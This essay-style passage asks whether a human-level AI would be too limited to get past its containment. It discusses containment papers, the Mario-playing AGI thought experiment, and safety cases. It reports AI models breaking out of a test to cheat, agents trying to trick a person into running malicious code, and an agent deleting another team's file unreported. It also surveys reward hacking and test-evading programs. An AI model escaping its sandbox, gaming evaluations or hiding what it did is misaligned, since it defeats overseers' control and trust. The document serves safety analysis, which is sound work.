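# Whether a human-level AI can be assumed too limited to exploit its environment

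## The assumption and the two arguments about clever engineers

Artificial general intelligence (usually shortened to AGI or "general AI") is an AI system able to do most kinds of mental work, not just one narrow task such as playing chess. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making such systems safe, adds that an AGI would perform at or above the human level across many domains, including ones new to it. A general AI is human-level if it is about as able as people at mental work, though this definition doesn't specify which people or which work. Many plans for testing such a system before trusting it, or for using it under guard, depend on barriers such as a locked-down computer, the lack of an internet connection, or an operator within reach of the power switch. Those plans fail if the system can get past the barriers. People often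 assume it could not, because they think a machine no cleverer than a person would be too limited.

A web browser is a small, familiar case of the same problem. When someone opens a web page, the browser runs a stranger's code in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for untrusted software. The page may draw in its own tab and respond to clicks, but it may not read the photographs on the disk. Suppose the page's author discovers that the browser mishandles some unusual input in a way that lets a page read the photographs. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system's rules ought to forbid. An author who uses it is exploiting the browser, which means using a feature of it in a way its designers did not intend and would have prevented.

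A system's environment is everything it can affect or that can affect it. For the web page, this includes the tab, the browser, the operating system, the network and the person at the keyboard. That person might hand over the photographs in response to a convincing message, even if the software has no flaws. For a general AI, the environment includes the task, the underlying software and hardware, any networks, and the people who deal with the AI.

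Containment means using external barriers to limit what a system can reach or influence, whatever its goals. The browser's sandbox is an example, because it restricts honest and malicious pages alike. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe AI containment as keeping the system in an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation. They also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a container that let nothing out would prevent its owners from observing the system inside. A useful container therefore has at least one opening.

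### The limits assumption

The limits assumption is that a human-level general AI would be too limited to exploit its environment in ways that matter. Such exploits include a program reaching a network its operators meant to keep it off, but not harmless ones like a game-playing program finding a glitch worth a few extra points.

Sotala and Yampolskiy make a cautious version of the assumption. They report what they take to be a consensus among writers on the subject that outside constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones, meaning systems far more intelligent than any person. A human-level system falls between the two, and they suggest that containment may be useful there. A research project that hasn't invested much in security might unexpectedly produce an AGI, and the AGI "might still be sufficiently limited in intelligence that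 confinement would work". They therefore see some value in cheap containment software that any team could install.

They hedge this heavily. They worry that such software would give researchers a false sense of security, and they call sole reliance on confinement risky even for an AGI whose designers planned for confinement from the start. They argue for having barriers ready in case the system turns out to be weak. Citing them for the view that it *will* be weak goes well beyond the text.

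A year later, Yampolskiy co-wrote a less reassuring paper. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers the common reassurance that people can always interrupt AI software, for instance by switching off the power. It argues that this will not always be enough, because an AGI that understands its situation can devise strategies to avoid or get around the switch. This argument doesn't require superintelligence, only a system that knows the switch exists, has some aim that the switch would frustrate, and has some means of acting on either the switch or the people who control it.

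For example, they imagine an AGI about as capable as one of the smartest humans, whose only goal is a high score in a Mario video game. Human players have already found bugs in such games that produce scores impossible in ordinary play. The AGI would have no reason to regard those bugs as off limits, since they would be as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. After finding that it could raise its score by exploiting flaws in the game, it might look for flaws in the computer running the game, and then in the systems beyond that computer.

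One weakness of this thought experiment is that players of these games pooled their discoveries over many years, while the AGI in the story is only as capable as one very clever person. Someone who holds the limits assumption would dispute that one such person, starting from inside the game, would get as far as the machine running it. Still, the story counts against the common view that barriers matter only when a system is hostile, or at least rebellious, because the AGI playing Mario is only trying to score points.

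Both papers also consider an AGI that arrives unexpectedly. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it might be weak enough for simple barriers to contain, while Babcock and colleagues stress that a system designed for a narrower range of tasks might turn out to have human-level general intelligence and be running without the safeguards it needs. The same system could be both weak and poorly safeguarded, and its team would not know which mattered more.

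### Two arguments from human cleverness

The off-switch reply leads naturally to a more general argument against the limits assumption. Call it the equal-ability argument:

1. Human engineers find ways past barriers that other capable engineers built to stop them.
2. They do this with general mental ability, knowledge they have learned, and some access to the barrier.
3. A human-level general AI would have about the same mental ability, and could have about the same knowledge and access.
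4. Whatever people can do with a given amount of ability, knowledge and access, a machine with the same amount could do too.
5. Therefore a human-level general AI could find ways past barriers that capable engineers build around it.

The conclusion is only that some human-level AIs could defeat some barriers, not that all of them could defeat every barrier. It depends most on the third premise, because "as able as people" might mean only as able as most people, and most people, including most engineers, have never found a serious vulnerability. Access also complicates the comparison, since a human attacker usually works from outside, can choose tools and is free to walk away, while a contained AI may have none of these advantages.

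The opposing argument starts from the same respect for engineers. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known case of this kind. Call it the builders' argument:

1. Only very clever people could build a general AI.
2. People clever enough to build a general AI are clever enough to build barriers that would hold it.
3. People who can build such barriers will build them before they let the machine do anything dangerous.
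4. Therefore whoever builds a general AI will restrain it.

Here the second premise depends on skill at one job carrying over to another, and the third depends on people actually doing what they are able to do. Babcock and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the third. A team that does not realise what it has built will not think to restrain it, and a team that does realise may find the strongest containment measures too burdensome to adopt while it competes with other projects. They have some sympathy with the builders on the technical side, however, because they think engineers could build a workable container largely from existing techniques. They propose overlapping layers of barriers, so that a flaw in one does not breach the whole container.

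Both arguments appeal to the cleverness of engineers, the equal-ability argument to those who attack barriers and the builders' argument to those who build them. These engineers often share a profession and have similar talent, and the two arguments draw on the same evidence. Each time an engineer gets past a barrier that other capable engineers built, it supports the first premise of the equal-ability argument and makes the second premise of the builders' argument somewhat less plausible. A barrier that holds for years against talented attackers has the opposite effect. Part of the dispute is therefore an empirical question about how often barriers built by capable defenders survive capable attacks.

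The builders' argument, however, is separate from the limits assumption, which is that the machine is weak. Someone can grant that the machine is as clever as anyone in the building and still expect the barriers to hold, so refuting the limits assumption would not refute the builders' argument.

### Could, would, and with what result

Discussions of AI escaping its restraints often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a system *could* exploit its environment, that it *would*, and that the result would be *catastrophic*. For example, a locksmith could break into most houses on the street, but the neighbours don't worry because they believe the locksmith wouldn't do it.

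METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a good example of how to separate the "could" claim from the "would" claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It grouped its facts under means (what harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). Means and opportunity together make up the "could" claim, and motive is the "would" claim. METR was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust. The "could" claim is therefore a matter of degree, and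 a yes-or-no answer would have left out the most useful part of the finding.

A few months later, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had left a test environment and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported the following week that, according to OpenAI, the models had no malicious intent and were trying to get the answers to the test. The "could" claim was plainly true of those models and that barrier. The "would" claim was also true, even though the models were not hostile, much as in the Mario story. The incident was not on the scale of what people call a catastrophe.

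The claims can also be true in other combinations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous even if it is not misaligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend. It may obediently help a malicious user. A model can also break rules while trying to be helpful, yet lack the ability to do much harm.

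The limits assumption is about what a human-level AI could do, which is the main question here. The AI's goals would matter only if it could exploit its environment. If it could, the assumption is false, even if the AI behaves well.

### The burden of proof

The possibility that a human-level AI is too limited to exploit its environment is not enough to justify assuming that it is. The possibility remains as long as nobody has ruled it out, but anyone who relies on the assumption to run the test or connect the system without further precautions needs reasons strong enough for what is at stake.

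*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe while it is in use. If a developer is 90% confident that a system is too limited to exploit its environment, there is still a 10% chance that it is not. To bring the risk from exploitation down to 0.1%, the chance that a system with the ability would use it, and that catastrophe would follow, must be no more than 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Confidence in the system's limits cannot establish that 1%, so the developer needs evidence about the system's behaviour and about the consequences of a breach.

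Clymer and colleagues also spell out what an honest defence of the limits assumption would look like. They use the term "safety case" for a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and "inability argument" for one that rests on the system's lack of ability. A red team, meaning specialists who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, first lists the ways in which the system, or people using it, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them. It then designs substitute tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out anything on the list. The developer has to show that:

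- the system fails these tasks even after training aimed at making it succeed;
- that training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has;
- the system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during use;
- the red team is competitive with the system and its users at thinking up dangerous strategies.

Clymer and colleagues single out the last requirement as hard to meet, because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy. The equal-ability argument explains why it is even harder to meet with a human-level AI. If the AI is about as inventive as its testers, their failure to think of a way out is weak evidence that it would fail too.

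A developer also can't simply let the system try and see what happens, because, as Babcock and colleagues observe, the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. They conclude that a container has to stay secure even when the system inside is significantly more intelligent than anyone expected. This means designing the container without assuming that the system is too limited to exploit its environment.

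Developers have still relied on inability arguments, which was reasonable for weak systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would mostly take this form, and that once systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds, developers would instead have to argue that those capabilities would not cause unacceptable harm. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged that this point had more or less arrived by August 2026. Citing the Hugging Face incident, they wrote that inability arguments will probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems.

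Barrett and colleagues also examined Google DeepMind's published case that its Gemini 2.5 model was unable to cause severe harm inside Google by scheming, which roughly means secretly pursuing aims its developers do not share. They found that the case assumed good oversight within the company and was arguably a case about control, in which safety depends on the measures around the system. Another company that bought the model would not have Google's overseers.

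## What "human-level" means

People who make the equal-ability argument compare a general AI to engineers who get past barriers, while those who hold the limits assumption seem to picture someone less capable. Both call the AI "human-level", and nobody can judge either claim without knowing which humans the term refers to. Babcock and colleagues' Mario player, for instance, was about as capable as one of the smartest people alive.

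OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) uses the term for a system that works on well-defined pieces of research while people direct it, some of them amounting to a few days' work for an experienced researcher. This definition specifies a job, a kind of task and a condition, whereas "human-level" alone specifies none of these and has at least four readings.

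### Four readings

In its most modest sense, "human-level" means about as able as the median adult at mental work. It is plausible that an AI at this level would be too limited to exploit its environment. The median adult can't read program code and wouldn't recognise a flaw in a sandbox even if someone pointed to it. A year of study would help, but most people would still fail to get past a barrier that professionals had built with care. The assumption still isn't completely safe, because the environment includes the AI's operators, and plenty of ordinary people have talked someone into bending a rule.

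On a much more demanding reading, a human-level AI matches the best specialist in every field, including computer security. No actual human meets this standard, since the best finder of software flaws is unlikely also to be the best network engineer and the best confidence trickster. An AI that met it would be as good at finding vulnerabilities as the best person in the world, and such people find ways past serious barriers for a living. Someone could still assume the AI is too limited to exploit its environment, but only by arguing that the best specialists couldn't get past this particular barrier either, and that argument needs evidence about the barrier.

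"Human-level" might also mean the level of a team of specialists. A team can divide a large system among its members, check one another's ideas and combine small flaws that different members found. The assumption that an AI is too limited to exploit its environment is even weaker for an AI that can do all this.

Finally, the phrase may refer to an average over many tasks, which can hide large differences between them. Suppose there are ten kinds of mental work and a typical person scores 50 on each. A machine that scores 95 on three of them and 31 on the other seven also averages about 50. If breaking software is one of the three, the machine's operators have to contain an expert at it, even though its average score is close to a typical person's.

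Real systems have profiles a bit like this. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures for its agents on the company's own research work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model. A single number for "research ability" would not describe any of these results well.

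The assumption that a human-level AI would be too limited to exploit its environment probably appeals to people partly because they use "human-level" in two senses. They imagine a general AI doing the work of engineers and scientists when they consider its value, but imagine a person of average ability in a locked room when they consider whether it could get out. A developer who wants a machine to do engineers' work is trying to build one that is well above the median adult at engineering, and has to guard it with that level of ability in mind.

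### Whether "general intelligence" is coherent

Pinker would reject this way of talking. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He made an exception for psychologists' *g*, a statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But he compared *g* to horsepower, a valid measurement that doesn't explain how a car moves. He found descriptions of general AI either circular, because they define it as "smarter" than people without defining "smarter", or mystical, because they credit it with the power to solve any problem.

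Others also doubt the concept. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites many works that dispute the notions of intelligence and generality on which the idea of AGI is based.

If Pinker is right, the equal-ability argument needs only a small change. Its defenders can replace "general mental ability" with a list of particular abilities, because getting past a barrier doesn't require general intelligence. It requires only a few skills, such as reading code, guessing how a system will behave in a case its designers overlooked, testing the guess, and perhaps writing a persuasive message. A machine with those skills would still be a problem for its operators even if it couldn't write a tolerable poem.

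The limits assumption is harder to defend. The inference from "no cleverer than a person" to "too limited to get out" requires a single scale of cleverness on which the machine ranks too low. If there is no such scale, a machine's ordinary performance at most tasks is little evidence of how well it would do at getting out. Pinker's scepticism about such a scale is also hard to reconcile with his own argument about builders, which requires skill at building an AI to carry over into skill at restraining one.

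His objection is a good one against a lazy version of the equal-ability argument. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, but this may not be as true of machines. A system's ability to prove theorems is weak evidence that it can break out of a sandbox. Finding out whether it can means testing the abilities needed to break out.

### What equal skill leaves out

A machine exactly as skilled as a given person could still differ from that person in ways that matter to anyone guarding it. It might think faster, and its operators could run many copies of it at once. If it had somewhere to store them, it could keep complete records of everything it had tried and read them back without error. It wouldn't get bored, so its thousandth inspection of a dull piece of code could be as careful as its first.

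The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the best-known argument from speed in a 1993 essay on the technological singularity. In his example, you are locked in your house and can exchange only limited data with your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

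In this story, a year of the prisoner's time is about 32 seconds of the masters'. If a master takes ten seconds to read a message, the prisoner has nearly four months to prepare the next one. The masters can't scrutinise the advice properly because they spend so little time thinking about it compared with the prisoner.

If the prisoner thinks at the same pace as the masters, the masters can spend as long examining each piece of advice as the prisoner spent devising it. They can also ask colleagues, and they may outnumber the prisoner ten to one. The prisoner might still get out, but the story no longer gives any reason to expect it. Vinge classed his fast thinker as "weakly superhuman", so the story is about something above human level and offers little evidence about a system that works at human pace.

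Between those extremes, operators can measure a machine's speed advantage and partly offset it. A machine that ran ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do 240 hours of thinking a day, equal to six 40-hour working weeks. Its operators could slow it down, limit how many messages it sends, or assign more people to read them. Each of these measures would make the machine less useful, as containment usually does.

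Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, has pointed out that copies of a human-level AI could be trained in different skills and then form a committee. Its owner could assemble ten specialists this way without having to find ten people. On Armstrong's picture, a system that starts as the equal of one capable person becomes the equal of a team without any improvement in its underlying design.

A contained system can't do this alone, because it would need extra hardware, the training, and a channel for the copies to communicate. But developers have ordinary commercial reasons to supply all three. OpenAI reports that its researchers already use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Sessions that can't communicate don't yet form a committee, but they still give the agents many attempts at whatever they are trying to do.

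### Many tries at one barrier

A barrier that stops nearly every attempt may still fail if an attacker can try a thousand times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turn out, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

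Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that this kind of attacker can't defeat the barrier at all, and a 10% chance that each attempt works with probability 0.01. The average chance of success on a single attempt is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is now only about 10%. A thousand attempts would almost certainly find a weakness the attacker can use, but there is only a 10% chance that one exists, so more attempts would barely raise the probability of success.

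| Number of attempts | Independent attempts, *p* = 0.001 | 10% chance that *p* = 0.01, otherwise zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Copies of one model are closer to the right-hand column than a varied group of people would be. The copies have had the same training, so they tend to have the same knowledge and the same gaps. If getting past a barrier depends on an idea that the model never has, running more copies won't supply it. Among a thousand people with different educations, one may have spent years studying the obscure component that is flawed. Copies vary a little, because models choose their words partly at random and operators give them different instructions. The members of Armstrong's committee would vary more because their training differed, so the committee would be closer to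 the left-hand column than the copies are.

This helps the defender somewhat, but it also makes a large number of breaches more likely. If a thousand companies each run the same model behind the same barrier, and each model makes one attempt, the expected number of breaches is one on either set of assumptions. With independent attempts, the most likely outcomes are zero, one or two breaches. With the shared weakness, there is a 90% chance of no breach and a 10% chance of about ten. The operators can't easily tell in advance which situation they are in, because the two columns are almost identical up to ten attempts.

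Both columns also assume that a failed attempt has no consequences. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of alerting an operator who shuts the system down for good, the system's chance of getting out before it is caught is at most about 9%, however long it keeps trying.

### Where systems stand

The most widely cited comparison between AI systems and people is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length, measured in human time, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that typically take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need far less time, or more.

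In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for publicly available models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, so the comparison with the median adult is already out of date in this area of work.

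The exact figure is less reliable than the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. One model's horizon that spring was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human times for the long tasks were more often guesses. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

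*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), found that changing the treatment of human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, though, a factor of 2.3 is only a little over four months of progress.

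The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty climbs steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

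The measure has another problem, which bears directly on the assumption that a human-level AI would be too limited to exploit its environment. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's cheating, which included exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

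These figures come mainly from tasks with checkable answers, and the models look much weaker on other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard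 for an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the real figure for Google. Faisal puts the real figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

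This is a serious objection to forecasts about AI replacing researchers, but it supports the limits assumption less than it seems to. An AI too unreliable for an employer, who needs work that is right nearly every time, may still get past a barrier if it can retry without being noticed, because it then needs to succeed only once. Naam's demand for reliability becomes relevant again if failed attempts raise an alarm.

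Much of the work of defeating a software barrier also consists of tasks with checkable results. An attempt to reach a forbidden file, for example, usually either works or fails, and the system can detect which. Developers can therefore train models on such tasks by trial and error, much as they do in coding and mathematics. Direct measurements of a model's skill at finding software flaws are better evidence of its ability to defeat these barriers than any time horizon.

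The steps after a breach are harder to check than the breach itself. To stay out, a system would have to choose what to do next, avoid attention for weeks, and judge whether an odd message from an operator meant suspicion. No test can quickly show whether such choices are right, and current models are weakest at this kind of work. This unevenness is consistent with METR's judgement that companies' agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but not make it highly robust.

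## How much intelligence it takes to exploit an environment

Since the 1990s, researchers have watched very simple search programs, with no understanding of what they were doing, exploit simulations, other people's software and even the physics of a computer chip. Some exploits do take cleverness, but people who assume that a human-level AI would be too limited to exploit its environment tend to think of exploits in general that way.

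Most of these cases come from evolutionary search, in which a program generates a batch of random designs and scores each one on some task. It then copies the better designs with small random changes and scores the copies. After thousands of rounds the designs can be very good, although nothing in the program represents what a design is for or why it works.

### Four targets

An exploit can target the scoring of a task, a flaw in software, a physical side effect of hardware, or a person.

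Scoring is usually the easiest part of an environment to exploit. Forgepoint Capital's *Reward hacking and the limits of targeted detection* retells a well-known case in which researchers wanted to evolve virtual creatures that could run or swim. The search produced a tall creature that reached a good speed by tipping over, which was useless for studying locomotion. The researchers had overlooked that a body can move quickly without walking, which was obvious once they saw the creature fall.

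*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts that Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered from researchers in the field, includes a good example from software. Students on a university course wrote programs to play a form of noughts and crosses on a board with no edges. One student's evolved player made moves extremely far from the rest of the game. The opposing programs tried to extend their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. The students who wrote them hadn't allowed for a move that far away, and the crashes revealed the trick.

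Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe a physical exploit in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular electrical wave, by letting a search rewire transistors on a circuit board. Some of the resulting circuits had the right sort of output, but Bird and Layzell found that these were radio receivers, which used the board's wiring as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating the wave themselves. Bird and Layzell had scored the output without checking where it came from, and hadn't considered that the nearby computers were part of the circuit's environment.

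People are harder to exploit by blind search, because random strings of letters don't persuade anyone. Language models are better equipped to persuade people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that agents being tested by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI systems, tried to trick a human into running malicious code.

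### A circuit nobody designed

The most thoroughly documented evolutionary case is an experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he set out to evolve a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with an output of five volts for one and zero for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the input, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit could use only 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

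A string of 1,800 bits configured the cells, so there were about 10^542 possible circuits. Thompson started with 50 random strings. None showed any ability at the task, and the best put out a constant five volts whatever the input. His equipment loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect apart from occasional spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials, a tiny fraction of the number of possible circuits.

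Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the final circuit mattered. He traced every path that could affect the output, and about half of the cells and wires were on none of them. He also held cells at constant values to see whether performance suffered. For a few cells it did, even though no path connected them to the output. They were probably influencing their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

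The chip's designers intended its cells to work as digital logic, with every signal either on or off, and engineers who use such chips avoid arrangements that would violate this. Thompson's search had no such rule, so it used whatever the transistors did. Thompson wanted this, so it was hardly a breach of security. But the search also exploited an earlier version of the scoring formula in a way he didn't want. Quirks in the measuring equipment gave a little credit to useless circuits that merely copied the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them until Thompson adjusted the formula to give them zero.

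A case from the collection by Lehman and colleagues is closer to the problem of testing a dangerous AI. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds in the main population began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the surviving programs stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. The programs had no concept of a test. Mutants that happened to react this way escaped deletion, and their descendants took over.

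These cases refute the claim that exploiting an environment requires human-level intelligence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) says that when a system that learns by trial and error gets an impossibly high score by hacking its environment, it doesn't "know" that it is breaking the rules, because it is doing what its designers specified.

That is less true of recent language models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. Their behaviour indicated that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed it when METR asked. Ofria's programs could not have done either. Current models can therefore exploit an environment with some understanding of it, and they can also refrain from exploiting it.

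### Cheating rates in current models

At least for cheating on tasks, the evidence doesn't support the natural expectation that, if blind search can exploit an environment, more capable systems will do so more often.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the average share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

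*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defined cheating fairly broadly, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Deleting a file takes no ingenuity, so a model's score on such a test depends much more on its tendency to cheat than on its ability to do so.

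GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test, but it also broke into the hardest simulated company network that the AI Security Institute had built. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a network whose design had passed a security review and in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute turned off the model's cyber safeguards for this test. It would have been wrong to infer from the 0.8% in Gray Swan's test that the model was too limited to exploit its environment.

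Training is the most plausible explanation for much of the spread. Within one company's range, newer and presumably more capable models often cheated less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are quite uncertain (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences mean little. But chance can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, and neither can ability if the most capable models have some of the lowest rates.

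The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reached a similar conclusion from different tests, in which models had to break into simulated systems while following certain rules. Every model tried to break the rules at least sometimes, and the institute found no clear tendency for more capable models to do so more or less often. It concluded that training methods, including training meant to align a model with its developers' intentions, substantially shape this behaviour.

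Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in many other ways. Giving the same model different instructions is an easier way to show that ability isn't the only factor in whether it cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models this way on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Strict instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under such instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

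Some of what looks like cheating may also be misunderstanding. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of its ability, on a computer with a chess engine. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, the model used the engine in none of five attempts, although it was just as able to use it.

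A low cheating rate could also mean that testers missed some of the cheating. The AI Security Institute warns that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect, so the true rate could be higher than the reported 0.8%. Even if testers caught every case, training a model to cheat less changes what it tends to do, and may leave it just as able to exploit its environment.

### The Mario player, step by step

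Ability matters a great deal in exploits that take many steps. Babcock and colleagues' Mario thought experiment illustrates this, since it starts with steps that blind search could manage and ends with steps that it almost certainly couldn't.

The AGI would first learn to run and jump. Trial and error is enough for this, since each small improvement in play raises the score. It is also enough to discover many of the game's bugs, which human players have used to create useful objects, skip levels and jump straight to the victory screen. A player that presses buttons at random may stumble on some of these effects, and if one raises the score, a learning system will repeat it, even if it has no concept of a bug.

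Players have also found ways to make the game run their own instructions, which lets them set the score to the largest value the game can store for it, 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion. This is much harder to discover by accident because it requires a precise series of actions, most of which don't raise the score. A search guided only by the score would have little basis for preferring a nearly correct series to a hopeless one. People worked out the series by studying how the game stores information.

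The AGI might be satisfied with a score of 2.1 billion. But Babcock and colleagues point out that software for testing AI systems on games sometimes converts the score to a larger number format before passing it on, which could allow a higher score. Nothing in the game would indicate this, so the AGI would have to suspect that another program was reading the score, guess how that program worked, and look for a flaw in it or in the computer underneath. Mistakes at this stage would be more likely to crash the game than to improve the score.

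If it got that far, the AGI might discover the internet, humanity, and other copies of Mario "suffering from low scores". To do anything about those other games, it would need to understand computers, networks and people reasonably well, including people who might object. Trial and error is a poor way to learn this, because a mistake could lead someone to switch the AGI off.

Babcock and colleagues observe that by this stage the AGI would have broken out of two restricted environments, raising its score by many orders of magnitude each time. Such rewards would strongly encourage a third attempt, but they would not have helped with the first because they come only after a successful breakout. The AGI's exceptional ability therefore matters only in the second half of the story.

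### What feedback is worth

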